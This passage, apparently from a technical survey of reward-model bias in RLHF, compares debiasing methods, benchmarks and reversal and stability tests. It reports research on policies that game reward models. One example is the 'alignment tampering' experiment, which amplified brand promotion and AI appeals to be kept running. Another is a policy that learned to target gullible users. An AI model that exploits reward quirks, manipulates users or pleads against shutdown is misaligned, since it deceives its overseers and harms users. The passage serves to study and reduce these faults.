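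A more flexible model need not lose anything. It could give 0 to every off-topic answer, 5 to a dishonest answer on the right topic and 10 to an honest one. These scores fit all 15 labels and keep a strong preference for honesty where it matters, between two relevant answers. But a model that rewards bold type in the same way, with 5 for plain relevant answers and 10 for bold ones, also fits all 15 labels in the original example. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data remove the arrow from A to C, but it doesn't rule this model out, because a bonus that applies only to relevant answers depends on the prompt and so counts as part of S in their diagram.

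The labels therefore give a reward model no basis for treating honesty and bold type differently. RRM works to the extent that a network drops a feature more easily than it learns when to apply it, and the same tendency would also weaken its preference for honesty. The published scores don't show by how much. Safety scores improved with the 9B model and did not change with a 2B one, but RewardBench's safety questions mostly test whether a model favors refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones, which depends on the prompt. Reasoning scores fell at both sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding, which would explain the lack of a gain better than a loss.

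They acknowledge the problem with ties between safe and unsafe answers. They suggest using a separate safety model to filter out new examples whose preferred answer is unsafe, or having a language model check the labels against rules on safety, style and factuality. Someone would then have to list the qualities to protect, though that list is probably shorter than one of everything to ignore.

### Averaging and compression

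An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, on the theory that they will make different mistakes. Nobody has to know beforehand what the mistakes are. If m models each have an error with a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

Averaging ten models with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 0.1, where a single model's variance is 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the variance only to 0.64, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6. Models trained on the same labels will share any errors caused by those labels. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

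Running ten reward models takes a lot of compute, so WARM averages their weights into one model. The original models share a starting point but are trained with different settings. As long as they stay fairly close to one another, the merged model gives roughly the average of their scores. In tests by Fu and colleagues, WARM prevented the early collapse seen with a single reward model, but its win rate fell during the second pass through the data, while the win rate with a bounded reward did not.

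InfoRM also works without a named bias, but it limits what the reward model can remember about an answer. It uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a tells you about b and is zero if they are independent. With h as the model's internal representation of an answer, InfoRM in effect maximises

I(h; label) − λ · I(h; answer)

The first term keeps whatever helps predict the raters' choices, and the second makes the model discard the rest. This can remove accidental details, but a bias that helps predict the choices stays in h.

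Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make this objection and propose a successor called DIR, which requires the developer to name the bias. A small classifier learns to predict, from the reward model's representation of two answers, which one is longer or more flattering, for example. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while giving the classifier as little information as possible about that difference. Training alternates between the two, because a weak classifier would make a biased reward model look unbiased.

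To compare the methods on flattery, the team added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 40% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those cases to the winner. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse answer. The ordinary model picked the better answer 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. InfoRM therefore achieved most of the improvement without knowing what to look for. (The test covers a single stock phrase, which is much easier to detect than agreement with a user's politics.)

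On RM-Bench, a test set that varies content and style separately, DIR reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47. It was much more effective on formatting. An ordinary reward model trained with a few added pairs that falsely favoured bold type preferred bold text 89.0% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%. Policies trained with DIR averaged 66.2 across nine benchmarks, against 62.8 with InfoRM, but more than four fifths of that gap comes from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where InfoRM's policy did unusually badly.

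### Editing a bias out of a finished model

Two methods from 2026 change an existing reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one with Markdown formatting such as bold type and lists, and one without. They looked for features that were consistently more active in the Markdown version, and found most of them in the first few layers. SteerRM sets the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model processes an answer.

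Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is better formatted. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs, where the right answer is better formatted, and by one point on pairs with equal formatting. Removing a preference for Markdown should have roughly this effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the models became less biased but no better at assessing content.

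When the team tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's activity, accuracy fell close to guessing. Reusing the features found in one reward model on another, Tulu, raised accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%, probably because Tulu had used some of the same features to judge whether an answer was clear. SteerRM also suppresses the features regardless of the prompt, even when a user requests a bulleted list or a block of code and formatting is part of the task.

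BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edits only the final layer, which computes the score as w · h plus a constant. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the answer, and w is the list of weights. For each named attribute, such as length, confidence or emoji use, the method calculates a list C of how each number in h varies with that attribute. It then replaces w with

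w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

If λ is 1, the new score has no correlation with the attribute in the data used to measure C. For example, if w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 0), w′ is (0, 1). Zero correlation would be too low if longer answers were better in that data, so the method limits how much each edit may reduce accuracy on held-out preferences.

A developer has to list the attributes beforehand but doesn't need to know which will cause problems. For each new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how closely the score follows them and by how much each edit would change the scores. Because it does this without labels, it can't determine whether long answers deserve their high scores.

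The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of bias. The RRM column shows the same models after further training with RRM's method.

| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

RRM's gain of four to five points on newer reward models supports the 2024 result. BiasReducer's edit raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict, which pairs an answer people preferred with one in a more tempting style, by 18 points, but only from well below chance to about chance. Qwen3-4B's answers were about 14% shorter after training with the edited reward model than with the original, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated them slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. For a Llama policy, the ratings were the same.

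### Finding a bias nobody has named

Adversarial auditing can reveal what belongs on the list. An auditor, either a person or another model, searches for answers that score highly but don't deserve to, and the developer adds them to the training data with corrected labels. The auditor doesn't need to know of a bias in advance. A search that finds nothing, like the one by Kwa and colleagues, is weak evidence of safety. The auditor also needs an independent way to judge whether a score is deserved. An auditor that shares the reward model's bias toward confident answers won't notice when confidence inflates a score.

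*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical conditions under which a method could separate quality from an unnamed bias. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors. Every rater cares about all the factors that make an answer good, and each may also respond to some irrelevant ones. Suppose two raters care about accuracy and clarity, but one also likes long answers and the other also likes emojis. The factors they share are the good ones. The proof fails if every rater likes long answers, because length then can't be distinguished from a good factor. It also requires the factors to vary separately, so that raters see some accurate answers that are unclear and some clear ones that are inaccurate.

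### When the better answers carry the bias

In RLHF, the policy being trained usually writes the answers that raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can bias the labels toward a feature even if no rater likes that feature. If a policy's best answers all promote the same brand, raters will choose them because they are good, and the reward model will learn to associate the brand with preferred answers.

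The researchers deliberately built such a policy by training Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Half were accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI. The other half never mentioned AI and told the user to do something harmful. The policy then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the resulting pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When 20 people judged answers to about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

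When two answers had similar content and only one kept mentioning AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of 1,000 such pairs. Training the policy with PPO then raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. In similar experiments with best-of-n selection, the same process amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, as well as sexism, militarism and appeals by the AI to be kept running.

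Hahm and colleagues repeated the training with three methods meant to resist unwanted features. The second column of the table comes from the 1,000 matched pairs, and the third gives the highest share reached during PPO of answers that mentioned AI.

| Reward model | Preferred the answer mentioning AI | Highest share mentioning AI during PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
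| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

All three still favoured the biased answers, and two favoured them more consistently than the ordinary model did. InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the keyword during PPO, but the policies trained with them also improved less. Their win rates against the starting policy reached only 64% and 70%, while the WARM policy's passed 90%.

WARM failed because averaging removes errors that differ between models, and all of its models had learned the keyword from the same labels. Averaging probably made their shared preference more consistent, which would explain the 96.8%. InfoRM keeps information that predicts the labels, and mentions of AI predicted them very well.

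RRM's swapped prompts should have helped, because they produce many pairs in which an answer mentioning AI loses for being off topic. Before the swaps, pairs in which only the winner mentioned AI outnumbered pairs in which only the loser did by more than 300 to one. Afterwards, the ratio was 2.5 to one. But the original pairs were still in the data, and RRM cannot detect that the raters chose those winners for another reason.

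The experiment did not include DIR, SteerRM or BiasReducer. Each might have removed the keyword's effect if someone had named the keyword, but a developer who knew to name it would already have found the problem.

An unbiased reward model didn't solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four models trained on other data, including Skywork-Reward-V2, and all four preferred the answer without the keyword in most of the matched pairs. When these models picked the best of several answers from the tampering policy, the share mentioning AI still rose, because the only good answers available mentioned AI. The labels could also do harm without the tampering policy. Reward models trained on them raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen3 policy that had never learned to link the keyword with quality.

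Retraining the reward model on new answers from the improved policy, known as iterative RLHF, eventually helped. By the fifth round, both answers mentioned AI in 64.5% of the pairs, so the comparisons now gave little information about the keyword. The keyword spread far more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. To catch tampering, the researchers looked for prompts where the policy's answers formed two distinct clusters, one scoring much higher than the other. This method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary one, and the most common phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you". But the researchers estimated the false positive rate at 56%, too high for practical use.

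An ordinary policy is unlikely to split its answers so neatly into helpful ones with a slogan and harmful ones without. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether tampering arises without such engineering. But even a weak link between bias and quality can be enough to amplify the bias. When the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Ordinary training may already favor length in this way, because informative answers tend to be long and raters who want information will keep choosing them.

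A developer who suspects that a reward model favors a particular irrelevant feature can break the correlation between that feature and winning by rewriting winning answers without it and asking raters to compare the two versions. GPT-4.1 preferred the answers without the keyword, which suggests that these labels would favor the rewritten answers. This method doesn't work for a bias that nobody suspects, because the developer wouldn't know what to rewrite.

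## Testing for missed context and misplaced sensitivity together

A reward model trained to ignore bold type may still ignore it when a user asks for the key terms in bold. To find out whether this kind of fix has gone too far, a developer has to test for missed context and misplaced sensitivity together. A model misses context when its verdict stays the same despite a relevant change that should alter it, and its sensitivity is misplaced when something irrelevant changes the verdict.

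### Two tests on the same answers

Suppose a user asks how to get to the fourth floor, and the reward model prefers an answer recommending the stairs to one recommending the lift. In a reversal test, the developer adds a relevant detail, such as "I'm on crutches", and the preference should switch to the lift. Pitis and colleagues built their pizza essays on this principle. In a stability test, the developer adds an irrelevant detail, such as "I'm wearing a green jumper", and the preference should stay the same.

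Stability tests and reversal tests are not very informative on their own. A model that completely ignores the prompt passes every stability test and fails every reversal test, while a model that switches its verdict whenever anything changes does the opposite.

A reward model can make both errors and still have high accuracy on an ordinary test set, because the set shows each pair of answers in only one situation. If 80% of the people who ask about the fourth floor can walk up easily, a model that always scores the stairs higher is right 80% of the time. A model that scores answers only by their formatting can also be accurate if the better answers are usually better formatted.

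### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Model A passes 50% of reversal tests and 98% of stability tests. Model B passes 96% of reversal tests and 70% of stability tests. Let p be the share of cases in which the change in context matters. Their error rates are

A: 0.50p + 0.02(1 − p)

B: 0.04p + 0.30(1 − p)

The two error rates are equal when p = 0.28/0.74, or about 38%. If context matters more often than that, B makes fewer errors. At 60%, for example, A is wrong in 31% of cases and B in 14%. This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If misplaced sensitivity did twice as much harm as missed context, B would be better only when context mattered in more than 55% of cases.

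The comparison also assumes that nothing is searching for B's errors. A stability test tries one irrelevant change, but a policy in training tries many and keeps the ones that raise its score. Suppose it tries k changes to a worse answer, and each independently has a 2% chance of fooling A and a 30% chance of fooling B. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^k for A and 1 − 0.70^k for B.

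| Changes tried | A fooled | B fooled | How often context must matter for B to make fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 10% | 83% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 22% |

If context matters in 60% of cases, ten attempts are enough to make A the better model: it errs in 37% of cases, and B in 41%. A hundred attempts succeed against A most of the time too, so its advantage nearly disappears and B's better use of context matters again. A model with a good stability score therefore delays exploitation more than it prevents it.

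Real tricks are not independent. A phrase that works on one prompt will often work on others, so a policy doesn't need to start a new search for each one. A policy can also exploit missed context by giving everybody the one answer that A prefers, but the table holds the rate of that error fixed.

### Prefix bias

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), from Meta and elsewhere, used short statements of identity to test the stability of reward models. They trained the models on HH-RLHF and on Reddit comments, treating the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. They then put a phrase such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." at the start of an answer. Because the phrase was in the answer and not in the user's message, it gave no information about what the user needed.

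The first measurement, auto-influence, compares two copies of an answer that differ only in their prefix. An unbiased model should choose each copy about half the time. The second, cross-influence, is the change in accuracy when the better and worse answers have different prefixes.

A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum chose an answer beginning "I am a woman." over the same answer without the prefix 98.8% of the time. This measures how consistent the preference was but not how strong, because the model read both copies together and the prefix was the only difference. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Without prefixes, the model picked the better answer 79% of the time. Adding the phrase to the worse answer cut this by 18 points, and adding it to the better answer raised it by 9. On a forum about workplace problems, accuracy fell to 47% when the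 better answer began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman."

The bias seems to come mainly from the preference data. Before training, the base models differed in which prefixes they preferred. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman." among the gender prefixes and tended to favour "I am black." among the racial ones. Models trained on HH-RLHF, whose answers are machine-generated, preferred answers with no gender prefix.

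To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of every training pair with random prefixes and left the labels unchanged. Prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Training with racial prefixes also somewhat reduced the effect of gender prefixes.

The new labels teach the model that the prefix never matters, which is nearly always true of a phrase at the start of an answer. But if a developer used the same kind of labels for prefixes in users' messages, the model would learn to disregard "I am a woman" in a question about heart attack symptoms, which can differ between women and men. The model would still pass stability tests, and the developer would find the harm only with a reversal test.

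### What the benchmarks measure

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh content. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, maths and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. The errors can be small. One wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer wrong one 4.66.

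Every answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer is right, and 74.7% on pairs in matching styles. It scored only 46.6% on hard pairs, where the more elaborate answer is wrong. A test set of only easy pairs would have hidden this weakness.

A high score on hard pairs can be misleading too. SOLAR-10.7B scored 69.4% on hard pairs, the highest of the 20 leading models, but only 57.5% on easy ones, so it seems to have been biased against elaborate answers. The cruder edit that Sun and colleagues compared with SteerRM had an even larger effect of this sort, raising one model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.3% to 81.5% but cutting its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.9% to 20.8%. It replaced a bias towards formatting with a bias against it. Style still biases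 newer reward models, including those that Liu and colleagues edited with BiasReducer.

RewardBench 2 covers more kinds of judgment. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, divided it into six parts, of which three bear on context:

- Focus includes wrong answers written for a slightly different prompt, so the model has to notice what the user asked.
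- Precise Instruction Following adds a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u", which only one of the four answers meets.
- Ties asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should prefer every right answer to every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

The leading model in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 with eight billion parameters, scored 98.4% on Focus, 81.2% on Ties and 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, where most other leading models scored below 55%. Models were much better at spotting an answer to the wrong question than at checking whether an answer meets an exact requirement.

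These parts come close to a reversal test, but they show each set of answers with only one version of the prompt. A reward model might score the answer without the letter u highest because that answer follows the instruction, or because the model would score it highest even without the instruction. Removing the instruction and scoring the same answers again would distinguish the two. RM-Bench also keeps the prompt fixed, so a model could do well on it and still ignore the fact that a user is on crutches.

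### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A developer chooses a reward model to get a good policy, so a benchmark is most useful if its scores predict how good the policy will be. The table compares several attempts to measure how well benchmark scores do this. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

| Benchmark score | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers, 113 reward models | 0.87 |
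| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n in counselling conversations | 0.63 (rank) |
| PRMB | Best-of-n in counselling conversations | 0.70 (rank) |
| RM-Bench | PPO, four reward models | 0.55 |
| RewardBench | PPO, the same four reward models | 0.21 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts only | RLHF with judges that write reasons | 0.37 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts and reasons | RLHF with judges that write reasons | 0.95 |

Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance well in best-of-n selection, but less well in training. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached. But some top-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy or were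 trained on different prompts.

That mismatch explains part of the gap between selection and training. The gap probably also arises because best-of-n chooses among answers the starting model already writes, which resemble those in a benchmark. PPO changes the answers, and the policy can learn tricks that the benchmark doesn't include. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models.

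The RM-Bench correlation is weak evidence. Its p-value of 0.07 implies about 12 data points, so the team seems to have counted each of its four reward models three times, once each for maths, code and safety. In a separate check that is more relevant to stability, the reward models among these four with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs produced policies whose results depended less on style.

The counselling figures come from *PRMB* (2026), which judged the selected replies by their similarity to a counsellor's, a rather indirect measure of good counselling. The last two rows come from *R-Align* (2026). Its judges all got between 73% and 76% of their verdicts right, so accuracy varied too little to predict much. Still, a score that also required sound reasons separated the same judges very well. Checking a judge's reasons may catch cases where it reached the right verdict because of a cue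 that happens to accompany the better answer.

Scores on Focus and Ties correlated less well with later results than scores on the other parts of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues point out that their outcome tests, in subjects such as maths, coding and factual recall, do not directly measure the skills that Focus and Ties test. A developer who kept only the parts of a benchmark that predicted such results might therefore discard the parts about context.

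### No bonus for agreeing with a cue

A cue such as "90% of people choose B" gives a model a shortcut if the majority is usually right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried to remove the incentive to use it. They added such claims to multiple-choice questions so that the claim supported the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and trained Qwen3-4B on the questions with GRPO. They hope to apply the method to language models that act as judges, but here the model answered questions and a program checked its answers.

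A right answer earns 1, and the team adjusts this according to the cue. (A further 0.1 for using the correct format doesn't affect the comparison.)

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue supports the wrong answer | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cue supports the right answer | 1 | −0.3 |

Wang and colleagues give the model a bonus for resisting a false cue but not for agreeing with a true one, because a model rewarded for agreement could learn to follow the cue every time. They argue that the best policy under their reward must ignore the cue entirely.

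The arithmetic doesn't quite support this. With two options, a model that knows nothing earns an average of 0.25 by always following the cue, and 0.60 by always opposing it. More generally, suppose a model gives the option the cue opposes a probability q of being right. Opposing the cue earns more when

1.5q − 0.3(1 − q) > (1 − q) − 0.5q

This is true whenever q is above 0.39, so an unsure model should lean against the cue. If the team gave the 0.5 bonus for every right answer, the threshold would be 0.47, close to the neutral 0.5. Balancing the cues makes them uninformative, and withholding the bonus gives the model a reason to lean against them.

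That push may have been useful, because the model tended to defer to cues before training. When the team trained on balanced cues and rewarded only accuracy, the results were indistinguishable from the untrained model's. With the full reward, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% under false majority claims and from 83.8% to 91.9% under true ones. It also rose from 77.0% to 84.4% without any cue, so some of the gain came from better answers in general.

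The team also tried training only on false cues. The model then kept its answer under a false claim 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6% and higher than the 80.0% from balanced training. But it kept its answer under a true claim only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%. It had learned to oppose the majority, and a test that used only false claims would have ranked this version first.

In a last test, true expert endorsements raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to verify authority instead of rejecting it. However, they define independence as giving the same answer whatever the cue, so an endorsement should make no difference to an independent model. The trained model apparently still used endorsements as evidence, which is often sensible but doesn't meet their definition.

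### Who controls the context

A policy can exploit prefix bias because it writes the answer and can add the phrase itself. It can't rewrite a stored prompt. This suggests a rule for designing reward models, based on who controls each part of the context:

- Context fixed before the policy acts, such as a stored prompt or the developer's criteria, may change the verdict freely.
- Context supplied by the user may change what the user needs, but not what is true.
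- Context that the policy can influence, such as its tone, its earlier replies or the user's mood, may affect the score only in ways that give the policy no reward for manipulating it.

This combines separate findings and still needs a direct test. Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy by giving the reward model a fixed opening exchange about truthfulness, which the policy could not change. The two-attempt reward shows what goes wrong when the policy can influence the context by setting its own starting point, and potential-based shaping shows how to remove the incentive to manipulate it. Liang and colleagues followed the same principle by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulated consequences. Wang and colleagues' balanced cues support the part about users, since a popular belief should not change the answer to a physics question.

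The rule fails in several places. For example, a user's false claim can change which answer is best without changing the facts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. "Canberra" is a good answer, and one that adds a paragraph on why it isn't Sydney is too long. If the user writes "I've booked a hotel in Sydney so I can visit the capital", the longer answer becomes the better one, and the reward model's verdict should reverse. A developer who put this pair of prompts in a stability test, assuming that false claims are irrelevant, would teach the reward model to prefer the less helpful answer.

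Claims about the user are harder still, because the reward model cannot check them. For example, "I'm a pharmacist" may change how much detail about doses is appropriate.

Fixed context isn't always safe either. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the policy couldn't change the descriptions of gullible users, but it still learned to target those users because their ratings rewarded this. Context may also stay fixed for only one round of training, since the next round's comparisons may contain answers the policy wrote, as in alignment tampering.

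A reward model's score sometimes has to depend on context that the policy has influenced. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose two messages ago, its next reply should correct the mistake, and a reward model that ignored the earlier message would not score the reply on whether it does. The developer can use this history without giving the policy an incentive to make mistakes and then correct them, by penalizing the first mistake at least as much as the correction is rewarded.

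### Whether better data would remove the trade-off

In the worked example, model A does better on one test and model B on the other. It is mathematically possible for a third model to pass 96% of reversal tests and 98% of stability tests, but it may not be possible to train one.

Several results suggest that training could reduce missed context and misplaced sensitivity together, at least for known cues. Kumar and colleagues made reward models less sensitive to prefixes, with little loss of accuracy, just by adding training pairs. Training on balanced cues improved answers under both true and false claims, while training on false claims alone made the model more resistant to them but worsened its answers under true claims. Those two runs differed only in their data. SteerRM's main edits also support this, since they hardly affected accuracy when both answers had the same formatting.

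Other results show that information about formatting and content can be hard to separate inside a trained model. When Sun and colleagues edited Tulu using another model's formatting features, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% even on pairs with equal formatting, so the edit must have removed something Tulu used to judge content. More data might keep the two from becoming entangled during training, but editing the model afterwards can't always separate them.

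Training a model to resist one cue also protects it only partly against others. Training on majority claims made Qwen3-4B more resistant to irrelevant personal details and slightly more resistant to false authority, but it didn't reduce position bias. When the right answer moved to second place, the model kept its choice 36.4% of the time, compared with 38.6% before training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the cue they injected. Even if a developer balances every cue on a list, a policy can still learn to exploit one that isn't on it.

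Part of the trade-off would remain even with perfect data, because some relevant and irrelevant changes look identical. Suppose 90% of the people who write "I'm a pharmacist" are telling the truth, and the best answer is detailed for them and cautious for everyone else. For these users, a reward model that favors the detailed answer is wrong 10% of the time, and one that favors the cautious answer is wrong 90% of the time. If the model has no evidence besides the claim, more examples can't reduce the error below 10%. If people learn that the claim gets them more detail, and the share telling the truth falls to 40%, favoring the detailed answer is wrong 60% of the time and the cautious answer becomes the better choice. Only information from outside the conversation, such as a verified professional account, would let the model distinguish the two groups.

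An experiment could measure how much of the trade-off comes from poor data. A developer would train a series of reward models on increasing numbers of examples of reversals and irrelevant changes, and plot the failure rate for each type. If both rates kept falling, the earlier trade-off came from the data. If one began to rise as the other fell, the cause would be missing information or the limits of the model. The developer would then need to train a policy against the best of these reward models and repeat the stability tests using whatever habits the policy had picked up, since those are the changes most likely to cause scoring errors.
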